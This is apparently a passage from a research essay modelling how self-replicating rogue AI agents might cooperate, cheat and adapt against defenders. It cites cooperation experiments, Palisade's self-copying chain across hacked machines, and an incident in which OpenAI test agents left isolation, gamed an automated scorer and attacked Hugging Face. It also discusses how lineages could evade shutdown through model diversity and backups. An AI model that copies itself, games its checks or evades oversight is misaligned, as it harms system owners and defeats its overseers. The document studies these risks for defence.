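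By similar arithmetic, selection favours an attack if the attacker gains more than *r* times what the victim loses, where *r* is their relatedness. Suppose stealing a server adds 0.3 copies to the thief's total and removes 0.5 from the victim's. Selection favours the theft if the two are unrelated, but not if they are exact copies. Selection is less likely to favour destroying a rival without taking anything. In a population of 10,000, the freed server would help every other agent about equally, while the attacker alone would bear the risk of attracting attention. The exception is a rival on the same host, since removing it leaves the attacker with the whole machine.

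### Cheating among copies

Two agents can be almost identical and still be unrelated in the sense that matters here, which is whether they share the tendency to help. For example, if every agent in a lineage helps any other member, an edit to one line of one copy's instructions could make it accept help without giving any, even though it still shares nearly all its files with the rest of the lineage.

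If an agent that neither gives nor receives help leaves one copy per generation, then with the same costs and benefits as before, each agent in a lineage of helpers leaves 1.15 copies and the first cheat leaves 1.20. If cheats start as 1% of the lineage, they make up half of it after about 105 generations. By then the average has fallen to about 1.08 copies per agent, and it approaches 1 as the helpers disappear. The remaining cheats each leave fewer copies than the original helpers did, but helping can't easily return, because a lone helper among cheats would leave only 0.95.

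Cancer is the best-known biological case of cheating within a cooperative group. Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, and most divide only when the body needs them to. A mutation that lets a cell ignore those limits gives its descendants an advantage over their neighbours, and later mutations can add to it. The resulting tumour draws on the body's blood supply and contributes nothing. Most cancers die with the patient, and each new body starts from a single cell, so mutations that arose outside the cells that produce a parent's eggs or sperm aren't inherited. A few cancers outlive their hosts by spreading to others, such as a facial tumour that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting.

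A cheating agent would be less tied to its group than a cancer cell is to a body. It could leave a lineage it had weakened and live off another, much as Tierra's parasites used the copying code of whatever host was nearby. A lineage could protect itself by starting each new group from a single copy, as animals start from a single cell, and checking that copy against the original. Checksums would stop copying errors from producing cheats, but an agent could still become one later through its own notes or edits, and those changes could pass to its copies.

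### Recognising relatives

Agents on different servers usually can't inspect each other's files, so an agent that helps its relatives would have to recognize them by some other sign, such as a code word in their messages. Any agent that read the messages could use the word too and receive the same help without giving any back. Such an imitator would spread for the same reason as a cheating copy.

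A lineage could make imitation harder by signing its messages with a secret key, because an outsider couldn't forge the signature. But every copy would need access to a valid key, so a rival or defender who captured one copy could impersonate the lineage. A copy that had turned into a cheat would also keep its key, so a valid signature wouldn't prove that an agent would help. Asking an agent for a checksum of its own files has a similar weakness, because it could send the correct checksum while running different code.

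Agents could instead help those with a record of helping others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which a simple rule of this kind holds out against agents that never help, which is

*qb* > *c*

where *q* is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. The formula has the same shape as Hamilton's rule, with knowledge in place of relatedness. At the costs and benefits above, agents would need to know the record of more than one in four of those they met. Rogue agents that changed their names to avoid defenders would make this difficult.

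Cooperation based on reputation can also break down when cheats are absent. An agent that helps everyone then does just as well as one that refuses to help cheats. If agents that help everyone become common by chance, cheats can invade again. More complex rules avoid this by protecting the reputation of an agent that refuses to help a known cheat.

### Experiments over generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop rules like these. In each generation, 12 agents met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. The donor saw what the recipient had last given, along with a short chain of earlier donations. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

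The results depended on the model. Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then collapsed. The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation must start above some threshold to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one.

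In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. This option seemed to help the Claude agents, which hardly ever used it. The Gemini agents punished each other in about 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Selection may not have caused all these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the way the models tend to write strategies could have moved the averages. Vallinder and Hughes had no control group to separate the two causes. Pilgrim and colleagues later included one in their arithmetic markets and could attribute three of the four changes they saw to selection. Vallinder and Hughes's agents were also told that only the richest half would survive, so they could plan for it.

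Newer work suggests that group size affects cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts an earlier study of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which cooperative strategies dominated under most conditions. That study used two-player games, where an agent can respond directly to a partner that cheats. The 2026 paper hypothesizes that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective.

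*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models had written their strategies as code beforehand. Users were more likely to copy a peer's choice of model and attitude if they saw that peer earning more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations with players in groups of 4 or 64, and the larger groups did worse.

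In the first game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. If everyone contributes, each player receives 2. A player who keeps the unit while the others contribute receives 2.5 in a group of 4 and about 2.97 in a group of 64, so a player gains more by cheating in the larger group. In the second game, the group avoids a disaster only if enough players contribute. In the third, players harvest a resource that can run out. Welfare in the table runs from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

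| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled contributions | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups protected cooperation because some consisted entirely of public-spirited players, who earned more than players in other groups. The same effect could help a rogue lineage whose members dealt mostly with one another. A large population of strangers that relied on one careless hosting company would be closer to the 64-player shared-resource game, and might use the company so heavily that the company noticed.

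The players in these games were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they had no way to build reputations or identify relatives. People also did the copying, which makes the simulation more like the breeder scenario.

The model an agent runs on may affect how often it cooperates more than many generations of selection would. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across four generations of OpenAI's models the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A rogue lineage that switched to a newer or cheaper model could therefore become much more or much less cooperative in one step.

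### A population threshold for growth

Many agents working together may succeed where a few would fail, an advantage of larger groups that these games leave out. Ecologists call this kind of benefit an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it.

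Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents that break into computers and start more agents there. They first consider agents that work alone. In each round, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a successful attempt adds κ (kappa) agents on average. Meanwhile the population loses a share μ (mu) of its members. With *N* agents, the expected change in one round is

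*N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, more than one attempt in five must succeed. At a success rate of 15%, a population of 1,000 would gain 75 agents and lose 100. A larger population would shrink at the same rate, so one of 10,000 would gain 750 and lose 1,000.

When agents cooperate, their chance of success can depend on the number of agents, *N*. Crawley and Tanaka assume that all the agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and adds κ*N* agents if it does. The threshold is still one success in five, but a population can reach it by being larger, even if no agent becomes more capable.

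They model the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps. More agents can search further, with diminishing returns, which gives

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate in a test with *N*<sub>0</sub> agents and β (beta) measures how much extra agents help. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, the formula gives these results.

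| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A company that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that any number would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled tests and measure how success changes. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

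The figure of 463 is illustrative and very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling β would lower it to about 86, while raising losses from 10% to 12% a round would raise it to about 2,000. Nobody has measured how the chance of establishing new agents rises with the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka rely on results from other tasks, such as reproducing software, where success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024.

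Expected growth also does not reflect the role of chance, which matters because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. At a success rate of exactly 20%, the population would typically shrink by 10% in four rounds out of five and grow by 40% in the other, ending about 8% smaller. For the population to grow in the long run, about 24% of attempts would need to succeed, which would take about 1,900 agents under the same assumptions.

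Several of the model's assumptions favour growth. In the model, new machines never run out, a larger population is no easier to detect than a small one, and useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents. In practice, agents might duplicate one another's work or spend much of their time reading messages.

The most important assumption for evolution is that the mix of agents stays fixed as the population grows. This excludes natural selection, including selection for cheats, which skip the joint work but take an equal share of the new machines. Suppose a population starts with 600 agents, above the threshold of 463 contributors, and cheats come to make up 30% of it. Only 420 agents would then be contributing, so the population would start to shrink. The cheats would still leave more copies than the contributors, so selection would keep increasing their share. Cooperation could carry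 a population past the critical size, but the population would keep growing only if something limited cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and the resulting message board led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

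Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat the automated scorer. One agent took over the notes of another that had the same task and was running out of budget. It then assigned work to other agents, which often delegated parts of it. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

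Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had little budget left or were likely to fail anyway. One volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This resembles Hamilton's rule, in that agents were most willing to make sacrifices when they had little to lose and could help many others. But some agents gave up a large remaining budget under pressure, and another cancelled its experiment after deciding that the risk to its own task was too high.

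The investigators saw little free-riding but some conflict. Agents sharing files used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. This often worked, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing messages, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents could use the keys to confirm that two messages came from the same sender, but not to identify the sender. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

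Selection among self-copying agents can't explain this cooperation, because OpenAI had launched all the agents. About 95% of them ran on one internal research model. According to OpenAI's report, that model had been in training while agents were using an earlier message board, which began in May when one agent left a note asking for a missing file. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Training may therefore have made the agents helpful to one another, although the investigators didn't examine this.

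Crawley and Tanaka would count each recruit as an addition to the population, and by that measure the group grew from one agent to about 1,200. But the recruits were already running, and the group depended on OpenAI to launch them and supply their computers. Activity dropped sharply after many of the agents stopped at once on 12 July. Habits, such as creating a personal mailbox on the board, spread by horizontal transfer between agents, without any copying of the agents themselves. One agent inspected another's mailbox about seven minutes after it was set up and copied the idea.

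Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Their transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they don't show how many others found it but didn't use it.

The incident shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale within days, without any evolution. It can't show whether such cooperation would last in a population that reproduced. An agent that read the board without contributing left no copies, so its behaviour couldn't spread. In a self-copying population, such an agent could have used the effort it saved to copy itself.

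## Whether rogue agents would adapt faster than defenders respond

A free-rider among self-copying agents would need many generations to take over, and so would an agent that had found a way past a new defence. Defenders would stay ahead if they changed their methods faster than such agents could spread. Nobody has measured this with rogue agents, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, a laboratory chain of copies, industry figures on human attackers and experiments with competing programs.

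### The pace of blind adaptation

A population adapts faster when its generations are shorter and when more improvements arise in each one. The number that arise depends on the population's size and the share of copies that carry a new improvement. Adaptation is also faster when improvements give a larger advantage, because each is then more likely to survive its first few generations and spreads faster after that.

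Suppose a steady population of 1,000 agents replaces itself every generation, one copy in 1,000 carries a useful change, and each useful change gives a 10% advantage. On average, one improved agent appears per generation. Its chance of founding a lasting line is about twice its advantage, or 20%, by the approximation used earlier. A successful variant therefore appears about every 5 generations. That variant needs roughly ln(*Ns*)/*s* more generations to reach half the population, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the advantage. Here that is ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 generations.

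| Change to the example | Generations until a successful variant appears | Further generations until it reaches half the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 46 |
| 10,000 agents instead of 1,000 | 0.5 | 69 |
| Useful changes ten times rarer | 50 | 46 |
| Advantage of 20% | 2.5 | 26 |
| Advantage of 1% | 50 | 230 |

In the original example, the two stages together take about seven weeks if a generation lasts a day and about a year if it lasts a week.

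A harsh defence can speed up the second stage, as in the earlier example where hard-to-detect agents took over after three shutdown campaigns. But it also shrinks the population, leaving fewer copies in which a resistant variant could arise.

Rival improvements also slow each other's spread. In the example, a successful variant appears every 5 generations but takes 46 to reach half the population, so about nine more would start spreading in the meantime. One lineage might have learned to disguise its network traffic while another pays its bills more reliably. If agents inherit only from their parents, no agent can have both improvements until one lineage happens to develop the other's as well. Until then they compete, and the loser's improvement usually disappears with it. Biologists call this clonal interference, and it limits how much a population gains from being large. By another standard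 approximation, a million agents would produce a thousand times as many useful changes as a thousand agents but adapt only about four times as fast.

### How design and sharing speed things up

Directed variation shortens the wait for a useful change. If one random edit in 1,000 helps, an agent that could test 1,000 edits against a copy of a defender's filter before making each successor would find about one useful change per successor.

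Horizontal transfer helps an improvement spread faster. If each agent with the improvement passed it to one new agent a day, it would spread from one agent to 1,000 in ten days, even if none of them reproduced. Sharing also reduces clonal interference, because an agent can adopt a disguise from one lineage and a payment method from another.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimated how much learning and design could speed up adaptation. In their model, the environment takes one of two states in each generation, and each agent chooses between two actions, only one of which lets it reproduce in that state. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members that choose each action matches that action's chance of success. Lo and Zhao raised one action's chance of success from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already had the right behaviour for the new odds, and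 the rest were adapted to the old ones. The table shows how long the population took to recover 99% of the growth it had lost.

| How the population adapts | Average generations |
| --- | --- |
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial change per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten trial changes per generation | 3.9 |

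Selection alone is slow mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. According to the formula, making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. Starting rarity hardly matters if agents can learn or try out changes, because those that lack the right behaviour can acquire it. Extra trials help less and less because, in this example, no trial can close more than half of the remaining gap.

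Learning isn't always faster in the long run, because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them. With these figures, learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to be faster than selection alone.

The model also favours agents that design their own changes, because every trial change moves in the right direction and an outside evaluator picks the best one. A rogue agent might notice that its copies kept disappearing without knowing what had given them away. When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a wrong target, the agents reached it just as quickly and stayed there, leaving selection to correct the error. If agents settled on choosing an action 55% of the time when 60% was best, those that chose it 60% of the time would have an advantage of only about 0.5% a generation. They would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to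 half the population. Defenders could encourage such mistakes by hiding which clue had led them to an agent.

### Measured times for copying and response

The best measurement of copying speed comes from the Palisade tests. Air and colleagues started one agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, copied its own weights, scaffold and prompt there, and started a new agent. That agent did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next one to a machine in India. Each target had a different security flaw, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

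The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from speeds and success rates it had measured. Starting with Claude Opus, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, so the population doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

These machines were deliberately vulnerable and the prompt named them, so real targets would be harder to find and enter. Each target also needed a powerful graphics processor. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines with suitable processors that an agent could reach and break into.

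Defenders usually take days or weeks to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In 2025 the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody found, so the true times are probably longer.

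Defenders are taking longer to patch flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which reports on a study by the telecoms company Verizon, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, a week before the patch came out.

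Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, are the closest existing thing to a population of rogue software, and some have lasted for decades. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes the Sality botnet's long life to its peer-to-peer design. Infected machines communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server to seize. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) describes SocksEscort, a botnet that ran for about 16 years. It infected 369,000 devices over its lifetime but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026, so a botnet can last a long time without staying large.

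Authorities have disrupted other botnets much sooner. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that Aisuru had been active since at least August 2024 and that researchers first described Kimwolf in December 2025. The US Justice Department and its partners disrupted both in March 2026, along with two others. Together the four had infected at least three million devices.

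Kimwolf also shows how directed variation can get around a defence. Home routers shield the devices behind them from the open internet, so older botnets had trouble reaching those devices. Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through home connections. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) calls Kimwolf the successor to Aisuru. If the dates are right, the change took at most about 16 months, and it came from human operators rather than from selection among copies.

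The Hugging Face incident is one example of how quickly people respond to AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on, so it could stop them once it knew. Defenders would have much more left to do after identifying agents spread across rented and stolen machines.

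At 54 minutes each, about 370 successive copies would fit into the 14 days that a typical intrusion lasts before detection, and more than 1,100 into the 43 days it takes to patch a flaw. Hiding gives no advantage until defenders start removing agents, so 370 copies would not amount to 370 rounds of selection for avoiding detection. Slow defenders therefore give a population time to grow while putting little pressure on it to hide.

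### Losing a whole lineage at once

Defenders can sometimes remove many copies in one action. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026, investigators redirected the traffic of machines infected by the Sality botnet and cut them off from their operator. Europol-backed work had removed parts of the botnet country by country since 2017. Copies of a rogue agent would be vulnerable to this kind of action because they share so much. One company might host the model they all use, one fingerprint might identify all their files, and one patch might close the flaw they all depend on.

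Such losses can doom a lineage that seems to be growing quickly. Suppose a lineage doubles in 80% of periods and loses 99% of its members in the other 20%. Its average growth factor is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 1.6, which suggests that it grows by 60% per period. But growth compounds, so its long-run fate depends on the average logarithm:

0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 = −0.37

The average is negative, so the lineage shrinks in the long run, typically by about 31% per period. In ten periods it would typically double eight times and crash twice, leaving 256 × 0.0001, or about 2.6%, of its original size. Across many such lineages, average growth over those ten periods would be about 111-fold, but almost all of it would come from the one in nine lineages that avoid every crash.

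The lineage whose growth factor has the highest average logarithm eventually outnumbers the rest, even if another has a higher average growth factor. A lineage whose members divide themselves between two actions can therefore outgrow one whose members all choose the same action. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, since a single failure can affect all of them at once.

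Their model concerns differences in behaviour, but differences in software would protect a lineage in a similar way. Suppose the lineage in the example consists of two equally common kinds of agent that run on different models, and each kind has an independent 20% chance of a crash. If survivors restore the even split after every period, the lineage typically grows by about 30% per period instead of shrinking by 31%. With three kinds, it would grow by about 48%. Selection would therefore favour lineages that keep producing different kinds of agent, even if one kind were slightly better in normal times.

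The even split matters because each kind would still dwindle on its own. A surviving agent must be able to create the kind that defenders have just removed, which requires a copy of the other model or a place to download it. The kinds must also fail separately. If both paid for servers through the same company, that company could stop the whole lineage. Lo and Zhao point out that mixing behaviours also gives no protection if every member of a lineage makes the same choice at the same time. Exact copies that receive the same information might well do that.

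Lo and Zhao's main example of a hedge is helping people. If people restore helpful AI systems after a failure but not selfish ones, a lineage can gain by doing some helpful work even though this slows its copying. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, helping uses 10% of an agent's resources, people never restore a selfish system by mistake, and the lineage can't restore itself. Selection then favours helping 20% of the time. The incentive to help disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people could. Rogue agents could seldom expect people to restore them, so they would have more to gain from backups and variety than from helping.

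### Arms races between programs

An experiment based on the game Core War gives some idea of how repeated contests change programs. In the game, which dates from 1984, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running just to stay in place.

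The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28%, because each had specialized in beating one opponent.

The next contests ran over many rounds, and each new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 separate runs, the champions became better at beating human-written warriors they had never met. Their behaviour also became more similar from one run to the next, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

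If rogue agents evolved in the same way, a long series of defences would make them harder to stop in general, whereas agents that faced only one defence would learn to beat that one and little else. Lineages might also behave alike even when their files had nothing in common. Defenders would then do better to look for suspicious behaviour than for known files, as Kutscher already recommends for human attackers.

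The experiment also suggests a use for old defences. When new warriors faced only the latest champion, the results often formed cycles, in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Making new warriors face all earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Similarly, a lineage of agents that had faced only the newest filter might have lost the ability to get past an older one, so defenders should keep old filters running where they can.

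Kumar and colleagues never changed the old champions, so those opponents couldn't adapt in return. The researchers also set the rules for which warriors survived, as in the breeder scenario. The experiment therefore shows how a program adapts to a growing list of fixed opponents, but it can't show which side would win if both kept adapting.

### Resistance to antibiotics

Doctors have spent decades fighting bacteria, which reproduce much faster than people can respond. Many can divide in less than an hour, while a new antibiotic usually takes more than a decade to develop. Doctors in Britain began using methicillin in 1959 against bacteria that had become resistant to penicillin. Within about two years, researchers had found strains that resisted methicillin too.

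Bacteria have several of the advantages described above. Their populations are enormous, resistance greatly improves their odds of surviving treatment, and resistance genes can pass between strains. Doctors can still slow resistance by using several drugs together, as they do for tuberculosis. If one bacterium in ten million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only about one in 100 trillion resists both.

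Defenders could combine checks in the same way. If one agent in 1,000 could get past each of two unrelated checks, only about one in a million could get past both. This works best against blind variation, because an agent that knew about both checks could prepare for both, and an agent that shared code with others could borrow a solution to each. A single piece of transferable DNA can likewise give bacteria resistance to several drugs.

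Antibiotic resistance kills many people every year, but antibiotics still cure many infections. This precedent supports the prediction that rogue agents would adapt to imperfect controls. It doesn't show that defenders would lose altogether, especially since they can update software much faster than anyone can develop a drug.

### AI and shared fixes on the defenders' side

The Decoder notes that AI agents could also help defenders patch flaws and defend against attacks, and calls the future balance between attack and defence an open question. Palisade expects AI agents to eventually dominate both sides. Neither offers data on which side would gain more.

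Defenders can share fixes with each other, which is their own form of horizontal transfer. A company that captured a rogue agent could publish a fingerprint of its files, and thousands of other companies could start blocking it the same day. Unlike rogue agents, defenders don't have to hide when they share improvements.

Installing a fix often takes longer than finding one, however. The Verizon figures concern flaws that organisations knew about but were slow to repair. CyberScoop quotes the explanation that there are "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". An AI system could shorten this backlog if it tested and installed patches as well as finding flaws, but finding more flaws alone would add to it.

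Shorter response times would greatly reduce the share of agents that defenders have to remove to stop a rogue population growing. If the population doubled every week, defenders who acted once every 43 days would have to remove nearly 99% of the agents each time. If they acted every 14 days they would have to remove 75%, and if they acted every day, only about 9%.

People may respond too slowly without automation. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security reports that most attacks that flood a website with traffic lasted less than ten minutes in 2025.

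Automatic removal would also cut off honest customers. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and new model servers, two signs of a self-copying agent, are routine in AI work. If a hosting company had a million honest customers and its detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each day, it would cut off 100 honest customers a day, possibly to stop only a few agents. The company could have a person review each case first, but every hour of review would give a real agent time to make another copy.
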